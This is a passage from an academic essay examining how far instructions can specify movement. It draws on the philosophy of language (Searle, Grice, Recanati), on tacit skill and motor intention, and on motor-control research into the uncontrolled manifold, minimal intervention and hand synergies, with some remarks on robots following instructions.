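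Other minimalists differ over how much of the meaning comes from the words and how much from the listener. *Two kinds of knowledge about truth conditions* reports that the philosopher Emma Borg resists Searle's verdict on odd sentences such as "John cut the sun". On its account, Borg thinks a competent speaker who understands the parts of such a sentence can understand the whole, even with no idea what sort of event it would describe. Bach (2006), in *The Excluded Middle*, objects that Cappelen and Lepore overlook a minimalism without minimal propositions. Bach holds that words can have a fixed meaning which, for some sentences, doesn't express anything true or false until the listener adds something. Seymour (2010), in *Speech act pluralism, minimal content and pragmemes*, thinks the rival camps are closer than they appear, because a theory on which different kinds of speech situation enrich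 a minimal meaning by inference is already a form of minimalism. On all of these views, an assistant who knows only the meanings of the words doesn't have enough to work from.

### What listeners infer

The British philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners get from the words to what the speaker meant. He supposed that people in conversation generally cooperate, so a speaker gives as much information as the purpose requires, tries to say what is true, keeps to the point and avoids obscurity. A listener who relies on this can reason from the words the speaker chose, and from those she could have chosen but didn't. The waiter might reason that the customer came to eat, that nobody can eat a steak encased in concrete, and that a person who wanted something so odd would have said so.

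One of Grice's tests is whether a speaker can cancel an inference without contradicting herself. If she can, the inference went beyond the meaning of her words. "Cut the grass, but slice it into strips, because we're selling it" is a coherent order, so "cut the grass" didn't exclude slicing. Recanati, a contextualist, holds that sentences have definite content only when someone uses them in particular circumstances, so he would say that the extra words lead the listener to take "cut" in another sense. On both accounts, the words "cut the grass" leave slicing open.

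The linguist Jerrold Katz, whom Recanati quotes, thought speakers rely so heavily on inference mainly to keep their sentences short. They can say "Thank God, he's gone" instead of a much longer sentence that identifies the man by the stupid question he just asked about the mental and the physical. Katz believed that the longer sentence is always available in principle. If Searle is right about the Background, it is never fully available, and brevity only partly explains why speakers rely on inference.

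Later theorists give inference a larger role than Grice did. Devitt (2021), a critic of their movement, calls Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's *Relevance* its seminal work. Sperber and Wilson hold that the meaning of a sentence is only a fragment of a thought, and that the listener has to infer the rest even to know what the speaker literally stated.

The Gricean account readily explains why competent listeners so rarely misunderstand instructions, but it depends on knowledge of restaurants, appetites and unusual requests that the sentence doesn't supply. A waiter who didn't know that customers want to eat their steaks could follow the same reasoning and reach the wrong conclusion.

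The words of an instruction also limit what a speaker can mean by it. Open University's *Searle's objection* describes a speaker who meets all of Grice's conditions for meaning one thing while his words mean another. Italian troops capture an American soldier, who recites the only German he knows, a line of poetry about lemon trees, hoping they will take him for a German. Searle denies that the soldier thereby means that he is German, because his words don't mean anything of the kind. By the same reasoning, nobody can order a car wash by saying "cut the grass", whatever she intends. Those words exclude a great deal, including washing the car, phoning a friend and taking a nap.

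### Where the shared understanding comes from

Recanati offers an explanation of why words depend on circumstances in the way Searle's examples show. A child learns "cut" by hearing people use it on particular occasions, trying it herself, and being corrected when she goes wrong, rather than by memorising a definition. She acquires a collection of situations to which the word applies, and judges whether each new situation is similar enough to the ones she knows.

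Similarity depends on what people are comparing and why. Recanati cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who asked whether Sweden or Hungary is more like Austria. If Poland is also in the comparison, people pick Sweden, because Poland and Hungary form an obvious pair. If Norway replaces Poland, Sweden pairs with Norway and people pick Hungary. Similarly, slicing the lawn may be close enough to familiar cases of cutting when people are filling an order for turf, but not when they are tidying a garden.

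The account also explains why so many assumptions go unnoticed. People learn the word "on" in situations that all have gravity, so gravity never helps them distinguish the cases where the word applies from those where it doesn't. "Put the cup on the table" is a clear order in a kitchen but much less clear in an orbiting spacecraft, where the cup would drift away from any surface. If Recanati is right, orders are most likely to go wrong in situations that lack a feature all the familiar ones shared, and speakers will find these cases hard to foresee because they have never had to think about that feature. An order may also go wrong when the listener learned the words from different situations than the speaker did.

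### Skill that its owner can't describe

Searle counts know-how as a large part of the Background, and other philosophers had argued earlier that know-how is hard to put into words. Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that a person acts intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule stupidly, for example by picking one that doesn't fit the case. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on without end. Michael Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, along a curve that depends on her speed and how far she is leaning. Few cyclists can state this rule, and learning it doesn't enable anyone to ride.

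An experiment on typing supports the claim that skilled people can lack such knowledge. Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, describes how Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump asked skilled typists, who averaged 68 words a minute, to type either whole four-letter words or only the letters in them that belong to one hand. Typing only one hand's letters made them far slower and less accurate. They could type any word fluently without knowing which hand types which letter.

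This result counts against the idea that a more detailed instruction always gives more control. "Type only the left-hand letters" is short and clear, and it specifies more about the movement than "type the word" does. But it worked much worse, because it divided the action in a way that didn't match how the typists' skill was organised.

Jason Stanley and John Krakauer, whose view Shepherd also reports, think that accounts like Ryle's give too small a role to knowledge that people can state. In their view, a skilled musician uses knowledge of the score to direct automatic processes, which practice makes smoother and less variable. This also fits the typists, who knew which word to type. The two sides disagree about where the intelligence in skilled action lies, but on both accounts the fine detail of the movement comes from something other than words.

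### How an intention finds the right movement

A listener who fully understands an order and intends to carry it out still has to move, and her intention leaves most of the movement unspecified. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia have argued that it is surprisingly hard to explain how the movement comes to fit the intention.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, ask us to imagine a person strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge her into freezing water. There is a lever to her right and a button to her left. She decides the lever offers the better chance and forms an intention to pull it. Her motor system then represents reaching for the lever, grasping it and pulling it, and these representations guide her arm. It can't be an accident that she intends to pull the lever and her motor system prepares to pull that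 same lever, so the match needs an explanation.

The puzzle arises only if some motor representations represent the outcomes of actions. If they all concerned only joint angles and muscle contractions, there would be nothing to match. Butterfill and Sinigaglia cite evidence that some do represent outcomes. A hand must close to grasp an object with normal pliers and open to grasp it with reverse pliers, yet some signs of motor activity are tied to grasping in both cases. Other signs differ between grasping food to eat it and grasping food to put it somewhere, even when the grasping movement is the same. Working with outcomes would also be useful for the motor system, since predicting the effects of every joint in the hand separately would be very demanding.

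The puzzle also requires that intentions and motor representations differ in format, as written directions differ from a route drawn on a map. An intention is like a sentence in that a person can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having decided which ones. Motor representations seem to be tied to what a body can do. When people judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand, they do worse if the pictured position would be awkward for a real hand, but they show no such effect when judging rotated letters. This difference between hands and letters disappears in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation. Butterfill and Sinigaglia infer that imagining a hand's movement uses a distinct format with the body's limits built in.

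Butterfill and Sinigaglia find two simple explanations of the match between intention and motor representation unpromising. One is that the sight of a lever triggers both, but people often see levers without intending to pull them, and what they do intend depends on planning and decision. The other is that the brain translates the intention into motor terms, which they reject because nobody knows how such a translation works, or even how to investigate it.

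Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own solution avoids translation. Someone who says "follow this route!" while pointing at a map doesn't need to describe the route, because the map shows it. Similarly, a surgeon might imagine making a delicate grip and think "do that!", where "that" refers to the grip through the motor representation involved in imagining it. Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that ordinary concepts such as grasping also work this way, once a person has experience of grasping. If so, part of what a listener intends when she hears "pick up the cup" comes from her own motor skill, and the same words lead to a less definite intention in someone who has never held a cup.

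Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie object that the person must first select the right motor representation to defer to, which seems to require the translation the proposal was meant to avoid. They propose instead that people store motor schemas, general forms of actions such as grasping, with details like the width of the grip left blank until perception supplies them. In their view, part of having a concept of an action that one can carry out is having the corresponding schema. Shepherd thinks a similar puzzle remains, because the concept belongs to reasoning and the schema to the motor system, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie don't explain how the two became linked.

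Shepherd bases a different answer on experiments in which people reached for targets on a screen. They couldn't see their hand, only a cursor that moved at 45 degrees to the hand's direction. In one study, Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer told participants about the shift and gave them landmarks to aim at. The participants corrected for it at once, but then their reaches drifted away from the target. Their motor systems kept adapting to the mismatch between where they aimed and where the cursor went, even though aiming to one side had been working. Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry ran the task for 320 trials instead of 80, and by the end participants had almost eliminated the error, some of them by deliberately changing their aim.

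Day and colleagues also found that this automatic adaptation was strongest around the direction in which participants most often consciously aimed. Shepherd concludes that the intention to aim somewhere must reach the motor system in a form it can use, and proposes that a single intention can have both sentence-like content and motor content. In these experiments, a few words of explanation, together with landmarks, changed the direction of people's reaches on the next attempt. But the words didn't stop the automatic adaptation, which pulled the reaches off target until the participants noticed and compensated.

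Gabriele Ferretti and Silvano Zipoli Caiani argue that the two formats overlap from the start. They cite evidence that the motor system helps represent concepts of action, so the concept of grasping is already partly in motor form. Christensen (2020), in *The skill of translating thought into action*, objects that they tacitly drop the assumption that no translation takes place. Shepherd openly accepts translation. Once translation is allowed, it is no longer clear why the intention needs to share a format with the movement.

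Christensen mainly objects that the problem assumes too sharp a boundary between thought and movement. One piece of evidence is a patient known as DF, whose brain damage left her unable to recognise objects by sight. She could grasp everyday objects normally but often took hold of the wrong part, missing the handle, for example. Conscious recognition of objects therefore seems to help plan the grasp. In another experiment, people opened drawers and turned over cups while memorising letters written underneath. The movements made them remember fewer letters, which suggests that planning the movements used some of the same working memory. DF is a single patient, and in later tests she also pointed inaccurately at things at the edge of her vision, so her case doesn't cleanly separate recognition and movement into two systems. Christensen takes this as further evidence that the systems mix.

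Christensen also defends translation by pointing out that people can fluently perform actions they have never performed, on intentions they have never had. A person who hears "balance the blue cup upside down on the third book" can usually do it at the first attempt. Stored associations between intentions and movements can't explain this, because no association exists yet, so there must be some systematic way of getting from new intentions to suitable movements. Christensen calls this translation in a broad sense, because the movement plan adds what the body needs to carry out the intention rather than repeating the intention's content.

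This argument seems stronger than Butterfill and Sinigaglia's reason for ruling translation out. Christensen points out that not yet knowing how a process works is a reason to study it, and people's success in following new instructions is good evidence that something like translation takes place. How the brain acquires this ability is less certain. Christensen suggests that the links between thought and movement develop during childhood and practice, according to what each skill requires.

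### What this means for the first premise

The sceptical argument starts from the premise that an instruction permits vastly many movements, and none of the objections above refutes this as a claim about the words alone. Minimalists give "cut the grass" a definite meaning, but one that covers cutting with knives as well as mowers. Contextualists hold that the words don't settle what counts as obeying until someone uses them in particular circumstances. Griceans hold that the listener supplies whatever the words leave out. Even when a listener understands the order as the speaker meant it, there are countless ways to push a mower across a lawn, and the listener's own intention doesn't determine which one they use.

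But if the premise is about the order as a competent listener understands it, Searle's examples no longer support the premise. Searle says the man who stabs the lawn has disobeyed, so stabbing isn't among the movements the order permits. Such bizarre cases help us find out what words mean, but they are a poor guide to what is likely to go wrong between people who share a language and a way of life.

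More ordinary failures are harder to dismiss. Under any theory, a man who mows the lawn at five in the morning and wakes the baby has cut the grass, and so has a man who mows it properly but runs over the garden hose. The Background settles what counts as cutting a lawn, but a listener can get that right and still do something the speaker would never have accepted. A considerate listener will probably infer that she shouldn't start at five, but she can't if she doesn't know about the baby.

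The philosophical arguments also give no estimate of how often any of this happens. They establish that the words don't fully specify what to do, and that people ordinarily supply the rest from shared experience, inference and skill. A newcomer who has never seen a lawn may hear the same sentence as a professional gardener but have far less to draw on.

An instruction can permit a vast number of movements that differ in only a few ways that matter. Two gardeners may hold their elbows at different angles and walk at slightly different speeds, yet leave identical lawns. The instruction doesn't need to specify such details. How many details can be left out depends on the task, since a surgeon's wrist has much less room to vary than a gardener's elbow.

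## How much variation in movement a task can tolerate

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that some of the movements an instruction permits are unacceptable. One permitted movement that would cause a spill is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show how many of the differences between permitted movements matter. Scientists who study human movement have developed ways to measure that.

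### Bernstein's problem and the blacksmiths

The human arm and hand have more than 70 muscles and 34 rotational degrees of freedom, according to Mulla and Keir (2023), in *Neuromuscular control*. Pressing a doorbell fixes only the three coordinates of the fingertip. Even a single joint can move from one angle to another in countless ways, for example by speeding up early or late. *Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality* (2019) gives the example of a task that fixes even less, pointing to a line, where any point on the line will do, in any posture and by any route. Bernstein asked how the nervous system arrives at one movement out of so many.

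As Latash (2021) notes in *Understanding and Synergy*, Bernstein sometimes described the main problem of controlling movement as getting rid of surplus degrees of freedom and sometimes stressed how useful they are. The first idea dominated the field for decades, but Bernstein's study of blacksmiths in the 1920s fits the second better. The blacksmiths had struck a chisel with a hammer hundreds of times a day for years, yet their strikes still varied. The path of the hammer's tip varied less than the movements of the individual joints of the arm holding it. The brain can't send signals to a hammer, so Bernstein concluded that the joints were correcting each other's errors.

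Bernstein had no strict way to establish whether the joint movements or the hammer movements varied more. Scholz and Schöner (2014), in *Use of the Uncontrolled Manifold (UCM) Approach to Understand Motor Variability*, point out that joint movements are measured in radians and hammer movements in metres, and that up to ten joint motions contribute to the hammer's three-dimensional position. They think Bernstein's intuition was right, and they developed a method that avoids the problem.

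Latash and others have since replaced Bernstein's problem of redundancy with a principle of abundance. On this view, the nervous system allows many movements that are good enough, instead of searching for the one correct movement and eliminating the rest. It uses the extra joints and muscles to keep the important quantities stable.

### The uncontrolled manifold

A performance variable is a quantity that must be right for a task to succeed, such as the position of the hammer's tip. Its uncontrolled manifold is the set of combinations of joint angles, or of finger forces, that produce the same value of that variable. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.) If the joint angles change within this set, the arm's posture changes but the hammer's tip stays where it is.

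To see how people use this freedom, researchers record many repetitions of a movement and calculate the average posture at each point in it. A matrix J describes how a small change in the joint angles, Δθ, affects the performance variable. Changes for which JΔθ = 0 leave that variable unchanged, at least approximately, so they lie along the uncontrolled manifold. Researchers then split each repetition's deviation from the average into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. V_UCM is the variance per dimension along the manifold, and V_ORT is the variance per dimension at right angles to it. Both are calculated from joint angles, so they have the same units and can be compared directly.

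If V_UCM is larger than V_ORT, the joints or fingers tend to compensate for each other. *Motor Synergies and Their Changes with Practice* (Latash, Jaric and colleagues, 2004) calls this compensation a synergy, and compares V_UCM to good cholesterol and V_ORT to bad cholesterol.

Suppose two fingers have to press on an object with a total force of 20 newtons (N), about the weight of two litres of water. In five trials, their forces are (8,12), (12,8), (10,10), (9,11) and (11,9), which average (10,10). The first trial deviates from this average by (−2,2), and the squared length of that deviation is 4 + 4 = 8. The squared lengths for the five trials are 8, 8, 0, 2 and 2, which average 4. The forces add up to 20 N in every trial, as the task requires, so all the variation is along the line of forces with that total. V_UCM is therefore 4 N² and V_ORT is 0.

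If the same forces had instead occurred in the pairs (8,8), (12,12), (10,10), (9,9) and (11,11), each finger would have varied by the same amount. But V_UCM would be 0 and V_ORT would be 4 N², and the total force would be right in only one of the five trials. The amount of variation in each finger therefore doesn't show whether the task can tolerate that variation.

### A limit that nobody mentioned

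Now suppose that the object breaks if either finger presses with more than 11 N, and that nobody has mentioned this. Two of the five trials, (8,12) and (12,8), break it, even though the total was 20 N both times. V_UCM and V_ORT for the total are still 4 N² and 0, but variation that was harmless when only the total mattered can now break the object.

Variation in movement is therefore harmless only if it keeps every performance variable within its limits. Instructions seldom list all of these variables and limits, but people often act as if they knew some of them. In *Improving Fine Control of Grasping Force during Hand–Object Interactions* (2018), people who lifted objects over an obstacle with their own hands used less force on the fragile ones.

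Some requirements leave much less freedom than others. The 11 N limit only cuts off the ends of the line, leaving everything between (9,11) and (11,9) acceptable. A requirement that both fingers press equally hard would leave a single point. *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* (Latash, 2012) describes a version with three fingers, in which the combinations of forces that give the right total form a triangle. If the person must also balance the frame on a narrow pivot, only a line within the triangle remains. With two fingers, these two requirements would fix both forces. Extra fingers and joints therefore let a person meet several requirements at once and still have some freedom left.

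How often an unstated limit causes a failure depends on the default distribution. Suppose the total is always 20 N and one finger's force follows a normal distribution around 10 N. With the standard deviation from the five trials, about 1.4 N, the object would break 48% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3 N, it would break less than once in a thousand trials, although the instruction is the same. Human defaults exclude some of what a task permits. Latash notes that people never produce all the force with one finger, and suspects that some as yet unknown optimisation prevents such extremes.

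### The walker with a mug of coffee

Latash's example is a person walking along a beach with a mug of hot coffee. The performance variable is the mug's vertical orientation, which depends on joints throughout the body and the arm. If the walker steps on a pebble, many of these joints move unexpectedly, but a synergy channels most of the disturbance into combinations of joint movements that keep the mug upright. The walker can also lean over and pick up a shell without spilling. In another version, someone opens a door by pressing the handle with the elbow of the arm that holds the mug.

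The same benefit appeared in a pistol-shooting experiment in which researchers stretched a rubber band across the shooters' elbows, disturbing the movement in a complicated way. Most shooters still hit the target on the first attempt, without practice. Latash also cites studies of neurological patients with poor stability, whose harmless variation (V_UCM) was unusually low, while their error-producing variation (V_ORT) was not unusually high. People who can vary a movement in harmless ways seem better able to cope with surprises, so a robot that repeats one trajectory exactly isn't necessarily safer than one that varies.

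Other aspects of the movement matter besides the mug's orientation, however. If a child is standing behind the door, the force of the elbow's push matters a great deal, yet an analysis of the mug's tilt alone would count differences in that force as harmless. Even an upright mug can spill coffee if it is full and stops suddenly.

### Correcting only the errors that matter

Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, explain why a good controller would leave some deviations uncorrected. They assume that the nervous system approximates the best possible way to perform a task, given that its muscles and senses are noisy. The best way is the one with the lowest expected cost, which includes failing at the task and usually also effort.

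Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost still to come when the body is in state x. For a broad class of tasks, the best command is

u = −Z⁻¹Bᵀ∇v(x)

where B describes how commands move the body and Z how costly commands are. The gradient ∇v(x) measures how steeply the remaining cost rises or falls as the body's state changes. If a stumble has moved the elbow but the person can finish the task just as well from the new position, v has no slope in that direction and the controller doesn't push the elbow back. Todorov and Jordan call this the minimal intervention principle. An unnecessary correction takes effort, and it can also create new errors, because stronger muscle commands are noisier. Deviations that don't affect the task therefore build up, which produces the pattern of a large V_UCM and a small V_ORT.

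In one simulation, two points start 20 cm apart and have to stop at the same place, which can be anywhere. They always stop close together, but the meeting place varies considerably from trial to trial. In another simulation, the midpoint between the two points has to end at zero. The distance between the points then varies instead of their midpoint, so they may stop far apart as long as they are on opposite sides of zero and equally distant from it.

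Specifying the whole movement to prevent the broken object can make a robot worse at its original goal. A controller that has to follow a detailed path as well as reach a goal must balance many errors that have nothing to do with the goal. Todorov and Jordan prove that shifting weight from the original goal to these additional errors increases the expected error on the original goal. A robot told exactly how to hold each joint might therefore spill more coffee than one told only to keep the cup level.

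But the principle protects only what the cost function includes. If that is just effort and the 20 N total, the controller will correct a finger that has drifted to 12 N only when doing so saves effort. A robot that followed the principle perfectly with an incomplete cost function could therefore break more objects than one that wasted effort keeping its fingers near 10 N.

People correct errors as they arise, but they also tighten opposing muscles around a joint. This can make the joint four to seven times stiffer, which limits the effect of a disturbance before any correction begins. For example, a person carrying a full mug through a crowded room may stiffen their arm before anyone bumps it. Berret and Jean (2020) point out in *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* that models of the kind Todorov and Jordan use typically fail to explain this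 tightening.

### Two objections to the measurements

*Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* (Sternad, Park and colleagues, 2010) shows that V_UCM and V_ORT depend on how the researcher describes the body. The paper simulates 500 trials in which an arm with two joints points to a line. The hand's position scattered equally in all directions around a point on the line, so the hand's movements showed no compensation. When the forearm's angle was measured relative to the upper arm, the variance along the manifold (V_UCM) was 227% of the variance at right angles to it (V_ORT), which looks like skilled coordination. For the same data, measuring that angle relative to a fixed line through the shoulders gave 102%, so the coordination seemed to disappear.

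Changing the coordinates stretches or squeezes the cloud of data points, and directions at right angles in one set of coordinates may not be at right angles in another. Sternad and colleagues object on these grounds to the evidence for minimal intervention as well, since it rests on the same kind of pattern. Scholz and Schöner reply that the choice of coordinates isn't arbitrary, because the body has receptors that sense joint angles but no known receptors that sense a limb segment's orientation in space. They also recommend checking whether the pattern disappears when researchers shuffle the data to remove any compensation between joints. This is a reasonable defence of joint angles, though it doesn't establish that the brain gives a degree of rotation at the shoulder the same weight as a degree at the wrist.

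The objection matters less for judging an instruction than for theories of the brain, because the set of movements that achieve the result is the same in any coordinates. In the two-finger example, every trial lies on the line of correct totals however one measures the forces, and the same two trials break the object. Someone who wants to know whether a robot's variation is acceptable can measure the spills and breakages directly.

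*Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* (Rácz and Valero-Cuevas, 2013) questions whether the uncontrolled manifold is uncontrolled. Twelve people held an object still with the thumb, index finger and middle finger for 68 seconds at a time. If all three squeeze harder together, the object doesn't move, so the paper classes this change as irrelevant to the task. It accounted for about 90% of the variance in the forces. Changes that would accelerate the object, in which the thumb pushes harder while the fingers ease off, accounted for 1 to 3%.

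The results so far fit the theory, but Rácz and Valero-Cuevas also examined how the forces changed over time. A quantity tends to drift unless someone is correcting it, in which case it tends to return. Over periods of 3.5 to 7 seconds, the strength of the squeeze tended to return, so people were correcting it too. Over periods of up to 50 milliseconds, the changes that could move the object showed almost no sign of correction. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas conclude that control is a matter of degree and that their results are counterexamples to both the uncontrolled manifold hypothesis and the minimal intervention principle.

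The result counts against a strict division into controlled and uncontrolled variables, but it does not clearly show that people were correcting something irrelevant. A squeeze that is too weak drops the object and one that is too strong tires the hand, so people have reasons to regulate it even when the instruction is only to hold still. The lack of correction within 50 milliseconds is also unsurprising, since the nervous system needs time to respond. On this reading, the list of performance variables was incomplete, and the participants supplied what was missing.

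### How instructions change what people correct

In half of the trials, Rácz and Valero-Cuevas also showed participants their total force on a screen and asked them to keep it on a target line. The share of the variance due to squeezing harder or more softly fell from about 90% to slightly under 50%. Total force had been largely free to vary, and people controlled it more closely once it became part of the task.

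Instructions can also affect corrections that are too fast to be deliberate. A suddenly stretched arm muscle responds after 25 to 50 milliseconds and again after 50 to 100. Forgaard, Franks and colleagues (2016), in *Perturbation Predictability Can Influence the Long-Latency Stretch Response*, report that the first response hardly depends on what the person intends. The second grows when people are resisting the push and shrinks when the experimenter has asked them to let go. *Stretch-evoked motor responses in the brainstem are modulated by task instructions* (2026) reports a larger second response in a forearm muscle when people were told to resist than when they were told to yield. The muscle wasn't more active beforehand when people were told to resist, so extra tension before the push can't explain the difference.

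Small differences in wording may matter. *Effects of Perturbation Velocity, Direction, Background Muscle Activation, and Task Instruction* (2021) distinguishes "yield", an instruction to relax as soon as the push comes, from "do not intervene", an instruction to keep up the same force without responding to the push. The two sound similar but put the muscle in different states. Only one earlier study, with two participants, had compared them directly.

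Which deviations people correct also depends on the target. In *Continuous Tracking of Task Parameters Tunes Reaching Control Online* (2022), participants reached for a target 30 cm wide, which in some trials shrank to 2.5 cm during the movement. In those trials, a sideways push deflected their hands less. Cluff and Scott (2015), in *Apparent and Actual Trajectory Control Depend on the Behavioral Context*, likewise found that whether people return to their original path after a push or just head for the target depends on the context. So a few words, or a change in what a person sees, can lead them to correct, within a fraction of a second, deviations they would otherwise allow.

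These experiments made the important quantity obvious to the participants. Latash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people also controlled a quantity that the instructions didn't mention. Participants had to produce a gradually rising force by pressing with some fingers of both hands, while the forces of their other fingers counted against the total. The task required them to stabilise each hand's contribution to this force, and before practice they failed to do so. But the fingers of each hand already worked together to stabilise the unmentioned quantity, the turning force that would twist the hand. After two days of practice, participants stabilised both.

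Latash and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from a lifetime of handling objects, in which unwanted twisting usually causes more trouble than slightly wrong pressure. Twisting a full glass spills it, for example, while gripping it a little too hard usually does no harm. If they are right, people by default control the quantities that mattered in their past tasks, and an unstated requirement is most likely to cause a failure when an unfamiliar object has an unusual weakness, such as the one that breaks at 11 N.

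## Whether coordinated movement has few enough dimensions for words to select

Habits such as keeping a glass from twisting count against premise 3 of the sceptical argument, which holds that an agent's own coordination and training don't make unacceptable movements rare. Coordination might also help more generally. If a body's joints mostly move together in a few patterns, most of the movements they could make separately never happen, and an instruction would only have to choose among the patterns.

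### Principal components of the hand

The best-known evidence for such patterns comes from an experiment that Marco Santello, Martha Flanders and John Soechting published in 1998. They asked people to shape a hand as if to grasp each of 57 imagined objects, and measured 15 joint angles. They used imagined objects because a real one pushes the fingers into place, which makes it hard to tell what the brain had planned.

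They analysed the angles with principal component analysis, which finds patterns in how measurements vary together. Suppose that in four grasps a person bends the index and middle fingers by (10,12), (12,10), (68,70) and (70,68) degrees. The average posture is (40,40), and each component describes a way of departing from it. The two fingers mostly bend together, so the first component is (1,1), which changes both angles by the same amount and accounts for 99.9% of the variance. The second component, (1,−1), bends one finger while straightening the other and accounts for the remaining 0.1%. Without the second component, the first two postures become (11,11) and the last two become (69,69), so each finger is off by one degree.

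The same method works for 15 angles. With two components, the approximation is

θ ≈ θ̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂

where θ is the list of angles in one posture, θ̄ is their average over all postures, v₁ and v₂ are the two patterns, and c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of each. Two numbers then replace 15.

*Analysis of hand synergies in healthy subjects during bimanual manipulation* (Jarrassé, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2014) reports that two components accounted for more than 80% of the variance in the 1998 data. The first combined bending at the knuckles with spreading of the fingers. The second combined thumb rotation with bending at the joints further along the fingers. Researchers in this tradition call such patterns synergies, whether or not they keep a performance variable steady.

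How much two components cover depends on what people do with their hands. *Quantitative Investigation of Hand Grasp Functionality* compares earlier results, which range from about 99% for gripping cylinders of different sizes to about 70% for exploring objects by touch. When people grasped objects that varied in position, shape and size together, two components covered less than 65%. A high percentage may therefore mean only that the experiment included few kinds of grasp.

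To control a hand, words would have to do more than select among the few coordinated patterns these results suggest. Even if hands had just two patterns, c₁ and c₂ could each take any value in a continuous range. The first pattern closes the hand, and how far it closes determines whether it holds a paper cup or crushes it. A simple gripper with one degree of freedom can crush the cup too. Having few dimensions rules out many strange postures, but some of the remaining ones can still be unacceptable.

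### Small components that carry information

The components beyond the first few might be random variation in the hand or measurement error. Yan, Goodman and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unexpected complexity of everyday manual behaviors*. Eight people grasped 25 real objects in 30 ways, five times each, while cameras tracked markers on their hands. Three of them, who knew American Sign Language, also signed letters and numbers. The researchers analysed only movements made without contact, which in the grasping task meant how the hand prepared for an object before touching it.

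Much as in the earlier results, three to five components covered 80% of the variance and eight to 11 covered 95%. Yan and colleagues then removed the components one by one, starting with the largest, and trained a program to identify the grasp from what was left. After they removed the 20 largest components, which together held over 90% of the variance, the program still identified the grasp more than half the time, compared with about 3% for guessing among the 30 grasps.

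A method that detects only straight-line patterns can give misleading results when the patterns are curved, so Yan and colleagues repeated the test with two methods that allow for curves. Accuracy again stayed above 50%. Noise that differed from object to object could also have revealed the object, so they simulated hands with only ten real dimensions plus noise of this kind. The program did only slightly better than chance on the small components of the simulated movements. In real hands, the small movements were also much more alike when a person grasped the same object again than when the object changed. Yan and colleagues conclude that people control these movements deliberately, and that even everyday grasping uses many dimensions.

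Variance measures how far a joint moves across a set of postures, which is different from how much the movement matters. In the two-finger example, suppose that (10,12) is the right way to hold a pen and (12,10) the right way to hold a small key. The second component accounts for only 0.1% of the variance, but it alone distinguishes the two grips. A movement can also vary a great deal because it makes no difference to the task. For example, if two fingers must produce a total force of 20 newtons, the share each one contributes can vary freely. Principal component analysis of such trials would keep the way the force is shared, which accounts for 100% of the variance, and discard the total.

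The result is limited evidence about what a hand needs, because Yan and colleagues removed components only from recordings. They didn't test whether a person who lacked the small adjustments would drop the object. The objects could also be identified accurately from the largest few components alone, so some of the information in the small ones may be redundant. A hand with three or four patterns might be good enough to pick up a can, but confirming that would require testing the grasps, because the percentage of variance doesn't show whether they would hold.

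One of the results also supports the hopeful inference. The ten leading components of grasping covered about 85% of the variance in signing, and vice versa, so two activities with very different purposes used largely the same patterns, at least for the larger movements.

### More patterns for using tools

In *Kinematic hand synergies differ between reach-and-grasp and functional object manipulation*, West and Hogan (2025) compared how people move their hands when picking up tools and when using them. Seven people wearing sensor gloves first picked up scissors, a zip tie, a screwdriver and two wire harnesses (bundles of electrical cable) as if about to use them. They then used the tools to install a harness on a mock electrical cabinet, a type of work that factories still do by hand.

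West and Hogan counted how many components it took to cover at least 90% of the variance, stopping when the next would add less than 5%. Using a tool took 5.6 components on average, compared with 3.5 for grasping it. Scissors were an exception, with no significant difference between the two, probably because the handles hold the fingers in place. A screwdriver leaves the fingers free, and its user has to turn it, shift the fingers, grip again and turn further. One participant needed eight components for this.

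The patterns themselves differed between the two stages, as did their number. The first, a general closing of the hand, was similar in both, but the later ones diverged. The patterns from grasping the screwdriver accounted for 44% of the variance in using it, compared with 92% for the patterns from using it. For the zip tie, the figures were 55% and 92%. Part of the gap arises because the comparison used fewer grasping patterns, as few as one for the screwdriver for one person. Variance also doesn't measure importance, so these percentages don't show how much of the job a hand limited to the grasping patterns could do.

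The difference matters for instructions because a short phrase can switch the robot from one set of patterns to the other. "Pick up the screwdriver" and "tighten the screw" are about equally long and clear, but a robot hand designed around the patterns of grasping might follow the first instruction well and barely be able to begin the second.

In *Explaining human motor coordination via the synergy expansion hypothesis* (2025), Tessari, West and Hogan propose a framework for such findings with three parts: mechanical, on how many synergies humans can have; developmental, on how people learn and develop them; and behavioural, on how people use them. The hopeful inference rests on an assumption about the first part, that the synergies form a short, fixed list.

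Research on walking suggests that the number of movement patterns grows with experience. *Complexity of modular neuromuscular control increases and variability decreases* reports that infants who make stepping movements use few groupings of muscles and that their joint movements are tightly linked. It also recounts Bernstein's idea that beginners freeze some of their degrees of freedom, leaving fewer combinations to try, and release them as they improve. If this is right, small numbers of patterns are partly a sign of inexperience. Someone teaching a beginner to use a screwdriver can't use words to select a finger movement that the beginner hasn't yet learned to make separately.

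### Whether the patterns come from the brain or the task

Joints could move together because the nervous system controls them in groups, or because the task and the anatomy of the limb leave little alternative. *On neuromechanical approaches for the study of biological and robotic grasp* calls the first a prescriptive synergy and the second a descriptive synergy, and explains why they are hard to tell apart. The movements that achieve a task already have fewer dimensions than the body, so recordings of people performing it successfully would show a reduction whether or not the brain reduced dimensions to simplify control.

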